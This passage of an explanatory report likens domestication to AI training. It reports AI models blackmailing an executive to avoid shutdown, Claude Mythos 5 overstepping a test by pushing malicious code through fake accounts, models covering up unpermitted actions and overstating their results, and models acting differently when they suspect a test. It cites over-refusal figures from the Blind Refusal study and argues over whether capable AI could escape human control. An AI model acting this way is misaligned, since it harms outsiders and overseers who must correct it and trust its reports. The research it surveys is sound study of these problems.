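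Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that domestic animals became similar because people changed the animals' lives in similar ways. Males no longer had to fight rivals or attract females as they did in the wild, food and predators changed, and captivity put new stresses on mothers. The benefits of features that had helped animals win mates no longer outweighed their drawbacks. If that is right, selection acted on each trait separately, and the traits could change together without depending on the same genes or cells.

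Researchers are still studying how tameness is linked to some other traits. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* connects selection for tameness in the wild ancestor of chickens with parts of the genome associated with brain changes under domestication. For now, the best-supported by-products are closely related to tameness, such as lower stress hormones, longer breeding seasons and the tame fox kits' success at following human gestures. The evidence that floppy ears are a by-product is poor.

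### Insecure code and hostile answers

Training can also change a language model in ways that nobody selected. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the requests said the code was for a security class. The harm therefore came from what the code implied about the assistant giving it, not just from the code itself. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment.

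In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice. They trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

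The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with rewards from a grader that gave incorrect answers high scores. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the grader can't have taught the model a whole malicious character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned something like it in pretraining and that the scores only brought it out.

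To look for it, they broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a certain kind of text. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the harmful training, then artificially strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see whether its answers became malicious. Ten features had the clearest effect. The strongest was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

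That is good evidence of a shared cause, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the five locations most involved in misalignment were the same in every model trained for the study.

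In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that a model acquires an evil character at all. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 test questions was to its activity on the training examples. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference.

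They also rewrote the training examples without changing the content, turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. This reduced misalignment by about half on average. In one model, the internal direction that distinguished misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 to the one after training on bad financial advice, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it behave worse.

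The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single question, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that the original model's internal activity partly predicts where it will appear. The two accounts are compatible if training strengthens a shared feature mostly on questions that resemble the training data. The newer results rule out a single switch that turns a model evil everywhere, whatever the training examples look like.

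The effect also depends on how deliberate the bad training is. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly malicious.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Many developers want their models to be pleasant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions with checkable answers.

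The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase estimated with its statistical model is 7.43 points. That is still a large effect, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

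When a user added a false belief to the question, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap was 6.8 points for the plain question, 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but length explained little of the rise in errors. When the researchers told two of the original models to be warm instead of training them, errors also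 rose, though less consistently.

These controls make a strong case that warmth itself was responsible, but why it had this effect is less certain. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm human writing may contain less blunt correction than cold writing. A model that learned this pattern in pretraining could become less frank when training makes it warmer. Warmth and error would then be linked in much the same way as tameness and white fur in the fox example. Alternatively, some of the warm rewrites may have weakened corrections while seeming to keep the content, and the models may have learned the fault directly from them. Checking the rewrites for weakened corrections, and training only on those that kept every correction intact, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

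The models in the study date from 2024, so its figures don't describe the assistants people use now. Newer models are more likely to show the same contrast between warm and cold training than the same size of error.

### When raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The warm models became more sycophantic without anyone rating their replies, but ratings can also produce sycophancy by rewarding it.

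Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies to users who have made a mistake, where one reply corrects the user and the other agrees. In 40 pairs the raters know enough to spot the mistake, and they always choose the correction. In the other 60 they can't tell who is right, and they choose the more agreeable reply 70% of the time. Although the ratings seem to favour honesty, because the correction wins 58 of the 100 comparisons, a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of question will learn to score agreement higher on the 60 that raters couldn't judge. Training then teaches the language model to correct people about things they could have checked themselves and to agree with them about the rest.

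Training can also magnify a modest preference among raters. In the earlier calculation, it changed the agreeing reply from the least likely to the most likely. The raters in both examples liked hearing that they or someone else was right, but none of them wanted a flatterer.

Real raters do show such a preference. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a large set of human choices between replies and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. This happened in a minority of cases, but as the example shows, even an occasional preference can lead training to select for sycophancy.

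OpenAI ran into this problem when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide the release was specifically for sycophancy.

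The trial users' approval was part of the problem, since people who enjoy flattery will report that a flattering model is good. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Developers have since replaced those models, so the 50% figure is not current. The participants' preference for flattery is less likely to have changed, and it gives companies that train on user approval a continuing reason to produce flattering models.

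### How close is the parallel?

Selection changed more than the targeted trait in both animals and models, but the mechanisms differ. Traits in animals are linked by shared or neighbouring genes, or by cells that build several parts of the body. In a language model, they are linked by shared weights, in which pretraining has already associated some kinds of behaviour with others because they occur together in human writing. We therefore can't infer anything about a friendly chatbot's accuracy from a tame fox's white paws. The results on warmth and insecure code would be just as strong if biologists abandoned the domestication syndrome.

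The evidence from models is better than the evidence from foxes. Belyaev's team had one tame line and could not rerun the experiment from its 1959 starting point to see whether a second would also develop white patches. Researchers can train many copies of the same model from the same starting point, change one thing, and compare the results, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with warm and cold replies. They can also strengthen or weaken a suspected cause inside the model, which no one has done in tame foxes to test the neural crest explanation.

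Some unwanted changes are also much easier to reverse in models than in animals. A breeder would need generations to undo a correlated response. When training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 harmless training examples, at least as far as their test questions could detect. But sycophancy is harder to remove by collecting more ratings, because the raters who would have to mark it down are the people it pleases. Developers need a judge who knows the right answer or who is not the person being flattered.

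## Do trained models follow human norms, or only conform to them?

A model can be pleasant and well behaved without treating any norm as a standard for its own conduct. The tests proposed for the sofa dog can also help show whether a model follows a norm or only conforms to it. They examine how the model behaves in new cases, when nobody seems to be watching, after a mistake, and when someone offers a good reason for an exception. They only work if the model knows the norm, and there is good evidence that current models usually do.

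### Knowing what people approve of

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. A group of 555 Americans had each rated how appropriate 50 of these scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

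The model's estimates differed from the real averages by a mean of 0.68 points, which was closer than any of the 555 people came. Three later models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each came closer than at least 96% of the people did.

The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because nobody asked them to guess the average. Someone who rates chewing gum in class a 9 because she doesn't mind it is counted as making a large error, even if she knows that most people do mind. Strimling and colleagues answer that people's ratings mostly reflect what they think the shared norm is, but they also suggest giving people and models the same task in future. The researchers credit the models' success to learning from text alone, but these models had also been through post-training, which could have taught them something about what people approve of.

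The models tended to make the same mistakes. The Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and the Claude and Gemini models also guessed too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models also underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble at the cinema, where mumbling is the considerate way to talk.

Models are less accurate about how norms vary around the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares their answers with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and finds that they understate the variation and get part of it wrong.

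Models also do well on harder ethical questions. Lazar reports that his group asked models to pick out the morally relevant facts in 1,000 short stories, and that adding irrelevant detail made little difference to their choices. The group also had models write marking schemes for answers to moral dilemmas, and these scored up to 89% when compared with philosophers' schemes. Lazar acknowledges that his group has mostly studied whether models recognise reasons, and much less whether they act on them.

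A model can predict what a norm requires without following it, just as a confidence trickster can understand honesty and still deceive people. When a model estimates that people would rate an act at 1 out of 9, it has only predicted their rating. The norm guides the model only if it also affects what the model does when the act would help it finish a task. Under Leibo and colleagues' theory, predictions can guide behavior in this way, but only if the model uses them to choose its own actions.

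### Carrying a norm into new cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools such as email. In one scenario, the model received information that a company executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

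In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. When tempted to do these things, the model did so 22% of the time on average across the three. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

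They then tried examples that were much less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best of the earlier training and worked as well. It also improved the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, much as teaching a dog to stay off the sofa may not keep it off the armchair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

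The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing the examples, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model trained on the examples misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of training on documents lasted through later reward training.

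These results are the best evidence that models can do more than conform to human norms. Learning to advise someone about a copyright dispute gives a model no practice in leaving an executive's private life alone, so the model must have learned something more general than the wording of the examples.

But two details make it less clear that the model treats the constitution as a standard for its own conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was continuing a dramatic story like those in its pretraining data. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A person who was honest only under her own name would have a weak commitment to honesty, but an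 actor can play a liar and still be committed to honesty. It is often unclear whether a model is more like that person or the actor.

Other attempts to teach values through documents have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before post-training. Documents about misbehaviour made models behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear once the models had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, models trained on the two kinds of document behaved about equally well.

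Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model to show compassion for animals. After training on about 3,000 documents, it scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage was gone after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The advantage may have come from the amount of training text rather than the documents' form, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

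One reason for such mixed results may be that examples of good behaviour fit more than one principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models different written principles and then gave them identical training in how to behave, and the models adopted different values. Similarly, a dog trained to stay off the only sofa it has ever seen cannot tell from that training whether the rule covers just that sofa or all sofas.

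Lazar's group looked for gaps in a different way. They wrote 100 series of seven statements, each statement clearly better or worse than the one before. For example, a series might describe a charity that saves ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. They repeatedly asked models to choose between these statements and unrelated ones. A model with coherent preferences should choose the charity more often as the number of people rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had only been pretrained. The models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches them to behave as intended. Lazar suspects that the character they acquire there doesn't extend far beyond it, but his group hasn't tested this directly.

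Researchers at Anthropic have reached a similar view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalized and others didn't, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical. They say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

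### When a model suspects a test

Dogs take more forbidden food when the person who forbade it leaves the room. It is hard to test whether models also behave differently when unobserved, because a capable model may detect that an invented scenario is a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

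A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out how often this awareness does affect behaviour. Anthropic examined one model's internal activity during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

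The size of the effect is important because a test mixes two kinds of case:

measured misbehaviour = (share of cases with suspicion × misbehaviour with suspicion) + (share without suspicion × misbehaviour without suspicion)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, it will misbehave there about 18% of the time. But if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the test result will be accurate however often it suspects a test. Developers therefore need to know both misbehaviour rates, which they can't get by counting how often the model mentions being tested.

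There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The Decoder describes a study of training intended to stop models from acting covertly. A model acted covertly more often when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and less often when they added such thoughts. The training had also made the model mention tests more often, which may explain part of the training's apparent success.

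The same doubt applies to more recent improvements. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the tests.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI had the same difficulty with four older models, including GPT-5. They had the models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But the models could distinguish tests from real use, which makes the result less reassuring.

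A model can also behave worse because it believes a situation isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

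In a separate test in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

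*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

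A sincere belief that nobody involved is real would be some excuse, just as an actor who stabs another with a rubber knife isn't violating the norm against stabbing. But Mythos 5 was more like a hunter who shoots into a moving bush because he has decided it must be a deer, and who is to blame for not checking. Claude's constitution, as cheema quotes it, says it is prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

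These incidents are stronger evidence against norm-following than a high rate of suspicion is. People also behave better when they think someone is watching, and many still care about the norms they sometimes break. It is harder to explain why a norm against harming strangers would have so little effect on a model that could recognize the harm when asked.

### Admitting mistakes

A model that treats honesty as a standard should correct its own false reports before anyone finds them. Researchers have studied this less than the other tests, and they have found little evidence that models do it reliably.

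Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models reviewing work done by AI. In fairly simple cases, a model gives a reasonable picture when a person asks for a critical review and warns it not to trust existing descriptions. But when a model starts the review itself by instructing further copies, it sometimes words the instructions in a way that makes the review much less critical. Models also sometimes write reports that convince reviewers they have achieved something when they haven't. These are one user's observations, without a controlled comparison, and the post is tentative about the cause. The observations suggest that models can find faults when asked to but may not look for them otherwise. Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

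Models make some mistakes in predicting how people correct one another. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares people's reactions to norm violations with models' predictions. Models with publicly available weights overestimated how often people would gossip about a casual acquaintance, by as much as 66%. They also overestimated people's anger and disgust. In most situations, people who see someone break a norm do nothing, and this is often the appropriate response. A model that acted on such predictions might be far more censorious than the people around it. Haugeland thought that censuring others was half of what makes a conformist, but a good conformist also has to know when not to censure them.

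### Responding to good reasons

The last test is whether a model recognises a justified exception. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In some requests, the rule deserved to be kept. In the others, either the rule was flawed, such as a housing policy that discriminated against families or a workplace rule that an employer had changed retroactively, or the user had a good reason for an exception. An automatic filter removed cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule. The team sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families and had another model classify the replies.

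The models refused to help, or offered sympathy and general advice that didn't solve the problem, in 75.4% of the cases where breaking the rule was justified. They helped in 24.6% of those cases, compared with 4.2% of the cases where the rule should have been followed. So they distinguished between the two kinds of case, but not nearly enough.

Many of the requests required knowledge that other people could use to cause harm, which is a separate reason to refuse. When the team left these out, the models still refused 59.6% of the time, although the gap between the justified and unjustified cases widened to 33 percentage points. Models helped least often (22.7% of cases) when the rule itself was sound but the user had a compelling reason for an exception, and most often (32.9%) when whoever imposed the rule had no right to do so.

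The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5% of the justified cases, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. These figures are probably somewhat high, because human reviewers found that the classifying model too often counted a reply as a real discussion. Even so, models often raised the right considerations and then refused anyway.

Simply making models more willing to help wouldn't solve this. xAI's Grok 4 helped in 58% of the justified cases but also in 33.5% of the others, a gap of about 25 percentage points, which is only slightly larger than the average across all the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped in no more than 10.8% of the justified cases. The Gemini and Claude models were best at telling justified cases from the others.

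Pattison and colleagues call these refusals a moral failure. The models may instead have been following a different norm, such as "don't help strangers break rules". A bank clerk may agree that a rule is absurd and still refuse to bend it for a customer whose story she can't check. The models likewise had only one side of each story and couldn't ask anyone else. The study also had no human comparison, and Lazar says his group would like to know how many of the requests would get a helpful answer on an internet forum. The results show that models respond poorly to good reasons for breaking other people's rules, but not how they would treat an exception to a rule about their own conduct.

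Developers increasingly want their models to use judgement where no instruction fits. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Claude's constitution, which is about 20,000 words long. Anthropic uses the constitution when training Claude, both on examples and with rewards. It wants Claude to understand the reasons behind its principles well enough to apply them in such cases.

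OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI also set firm boundaries and kept its models subject to human oversight. OpenAI said it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

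Lazar similarly argues that any set of instructions will be incomplete and need interpretation, because an agent can meet far more situations than anyone could list. He blamed an earlier version of the Model Spec for the high refusal rates of OpenAI's models. The *Blind Refusal* experiments were run before the October revision, so they can't show whether the new version helps. A model could also learn to quote either document without being guided by it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models which remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which suggests that they had learned more than the text.

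### Conformity only, or uneven norm-following?

People who know these models well disagree about how good their behaviour is overall. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. The title of the Redwood Research post states the opposite view. Part of the disagreement is about how often models misbehave, but knowing that wouldn't settle whether their good behaviour comes from following norms.

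One reading is that models only conform to human norms. Training has taught them which replies people approve of in which settings, and they behave less well outside those settings. This reading is close to Browning and LeCun's view of chatbots. It explains why training on near-copies of a test doesn't improve behaviour elsewhere, why models behave differently when they suspect a test, and why a model can write that an action would harm people and then take it.

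This reading has to explain why training on ethical advice changed how models acted in situations that looked quite different. Its defenders could say that the models learned a very broad habit of behaving like a thoughtful character, which would be pattern-governed behaviour in Sellars's sense and wouldn't require any grasp of a norm. They could add that the models may have suspected a test. Both replies are possible, but the broader the habit is, and the more it depends on reasons, the less it differs from following a norm as this report defines it. That definition doesn't require feelings or a concern for one's reputation.

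The other reading is that models follow some norms in some settings. This explains the advice results and the models' limited ability to tell fair rules from unfair ones. It explains the security incidents less well. Its defenders could argue that people also find bad excuses for doing what they want, and that a driver who speeds when late for work may sincerely believe in speed limits. But if every failure counts as weakness or self-deception, no evidence could count against the claim that models follow norms. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to specify which norm a model follows and in which settings.

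The evidence supports different answers for different norms. Claude models trained on reasons and principles seem to have something like a standard against blackmail, since they refrain from it in situations unlike their training. Mythos 5 had no comparably firm standard against harming outsiders during a technical task, even though it could recognise the harm, so it is better described as only conforming to that norm. The conclusion about blackmail is provisional, because it would be wrong if researchers found that the models' restraint depended on suspecting a test.

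## Would domestication hold if the domesticated party became the more capable one?

The history of dogs can't show whether an AI system that fits human norms now would still do so once it was better than people at planning, persuasion and getting round restrictions. Horses and oxen are much stronger than people, but no domesticated animal has ever outthought its breeders, so people have never had to rely on goodwill alone. If a dog keeps escaping, for example, its owner can build a taller fence. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have approached the question of whether AI systems would keep to human norms by asking what kind of selection these systems undergo.

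### The case that competition favours selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks that competition will produce AI systems that act against human interests. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts with three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Natural selection takes place in any population that has:

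- variation, meaning that individuals differ
- retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones
- differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. Web browsers meet them. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft then built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems meet them too, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones or at least reuse their data and designs, and copy whatever succeeds.

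To show why this would favour selfishness, Hendrycks imagines companies that let AI agents run much of their business. Some tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. Agents would also spread more easily if they were hard to switch off, gained control of resources, or merely looked useful.

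Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, although it knows nothing about genes. Many generations of AI systems could pass within minutes, and a highly intelligent system could anticipate attempts to contain it. Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on us.

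Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. This is clearer in the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and relative fitness + average change in copying

Relative fitness is the number of copies a variant leaves, divided by the average number. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term covers changes during copying, and gives more weight to variants that leave more copies. Willingness to break the law will spread if it brings in customers, and decline if courts shut down the companies that profit from it. The equation holds in both cases, so Hendrycks's conclusion depends on what competition rewards.

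### Who controls reproduction?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks expects from selection.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which individuals reproduce, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems count as fully domesticated, since developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI chose to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild.

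A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, just as people have bred some dogs for aggression. Boudry and Friederich give the American Bully XL as an example of such a dog. They claim only that the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want. They agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, selection would favour selfish and domineering ones.

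Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that a developer who selects against selfishness may end up with a less competitive system, while other developers build more selfish ones. By the time people discover the problem, they may also depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses, and so more ways to fail, and because engineers understand much less of how it works. The comparison also assumes that customers can see failures, as they can with plane crashes, but a company may never learn that its AI agent got a good result by misleading someone.

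Control of reproduction is also a stricter test of domestication than the definition used so far, which requires only human influence. Most of the world's dogs are scavengers that largely choose their own mates, so under that test they would be partly domesticated at best, like house cats. Yet they live close to people, usually without trouble. A population can therefore stay fairly docile without breeders if animals that get on with people do better than those that don't. For AI, this means that who does the copying matters less than whether good behaviour towards people still helps a system to spread.

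### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens.

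An ecosystem can be very simple. In Tierra, an experiment on ordinary computers, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone planning it, parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites.

Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving in this direction. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because people wrote the programming tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right about the present system. But people no longer choose the individual changes, so the tests have to catch any unwanted ones.

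The more serious objection to the comparison with dogs concerns intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reproduces a diagram from the paper. According to its caption, people stayed in control of animals because breeders selected for traits that don't affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction, but developers will select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Boudry quotes the paper's phrase for this, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

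The claim about animals is wrong as it stands. Aggression directly affects control, because an animal that attacks its handler is hard to pen, move or mate. Belyaev's foxes became easier to handle because his team selected for that, and Boudry and Friederich describe people removing aggressive dogs in the same way. According to the institute's own article, thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable.

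The objection can be revised, however. People selected dogs for docility and never had to select them for the ability to outwit people. AI developers select for both good behaviour and capability, and the result depends on the strength of each kind of selection and how the traits are linked. If greater capability tends to make a system harder to control, developers have to select for controllability strongly enough to compensate. Dogs provide no evidence about how strong that selection would have to be.

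Boudry offers chess as a counterexample. Programmers have spent decades making chess computers stronger, and the computers now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. But a chess program can act only on the board and has no information about the people who might switch it off. A system that can write software, send messages and predict how its developers will react has far more ways to avoid control.

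A system can also become harder to control without becoming less willing to obey. A dog that works out how to open the garden gate may be as friendly as before, but its owner can no longer rely on the gate. Similarly, a model with good motives may produce a plan too complex for any person to check. Boudry's argument deals mainly with motives, but control also depends on the difference in ability between the two parties.

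Boudry also argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Language models have another possible source, because the human writing they are pretrained on is full of characters who want to survive and get their way. Boudry himself cites this to explain why models sometimes produce threats or blackmail, which he regards as continuing a story. But if a model has access to real email, its blackmail does the victim just as much harm either way.

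### Many breeders

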